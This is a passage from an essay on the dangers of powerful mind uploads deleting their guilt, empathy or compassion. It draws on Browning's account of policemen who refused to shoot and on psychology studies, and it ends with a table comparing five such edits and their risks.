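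A request for the edit is therefore some evidence, though not proof, that a person has a plan that empathy or guilt would hinder. The edit would also appeal to people with scrupulosity, exhausted nurses and anyone else who suffers from these feelings without having done wrong. But most of them would probably be content with a milder edit that made the pain fade sooner, so someone who insisted on removing the feeling completely would be more concerning.

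Employers and governments might want these feelings removed more than uploads do. Browning found that most of the policemen who refused to shoot said they were too weak, which spared them from criticising their comrades or the regime. Their officers usually left them alone. If the officers could have cured this weakness, a man who still refused would have had to admit that he thought the killing was wrong. That would have been much riskier, because the regime tolerated individual refusals but arrested people who urged others to refuse. An upload might likewise lose the excuse that it could not bear to do something, because its employer could offer to remove the feeling.

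### Five possible edits

The table compares five edits to a powerful upload, assuming nobody can punish it and the edit leaves its intelligence and self-control intact. An upload that deletes only shared distress no longer suffers when others do, but can still share their joy or relief. Deleting all affective empathy removes shared joy and relief too. An upload with good aims wants to help people but may be wrong about how. One with bad aims wants something like money or power and is willing to hurt people to get it, though it may still feel bad about doing so.

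| Edit | Restraint that remains | Best evidence | Main danger with good aims | Main danger with bad aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt only | Affective empathy, compassion and principles | Tang and colleagues: guilt made people compensate those they had harmed, but hardly made them kinder to others | It hides its mistakes and continues a harmful plan with a clear conscience | It breaks promises and cheats people it does not pity |
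| Shared distress only | Guilt, compassion and principles | Singer and Klimecki: training in compassion reduced the distress that volunteers felt at others' suffering | It overlooks harm that distress would have made it notice | It loses the kind of revulsion that made some policemen stop shooting |
| All affective empathy, with compassion kept | Guilt, compassion and principles | Vachon and colleagues: people with less empathy were only slightly more aggressive | Its compassion slowly fades if it depended on shared feeling | It can frighten people without feeling any of their fear |
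| Compassion only | Guilt, affective empathy and principles | Phan and colleagues: dementia patients who were readier to harm a stranger for money tended to have less compassion | It follows its rules and stops looking for better ways to help | It avoids seeing its victims suffer but goes on harming them |
| Guilt, affective empathy and compassion | Principles, habits and self-interest | Ritchie and colleagues: callousness and lack of guilt predicted aggression in young people better than low empathy did | It may no longer care enough to pursue its good aims | It harms anyone whose loss would benefit it, unless its principles still move it |
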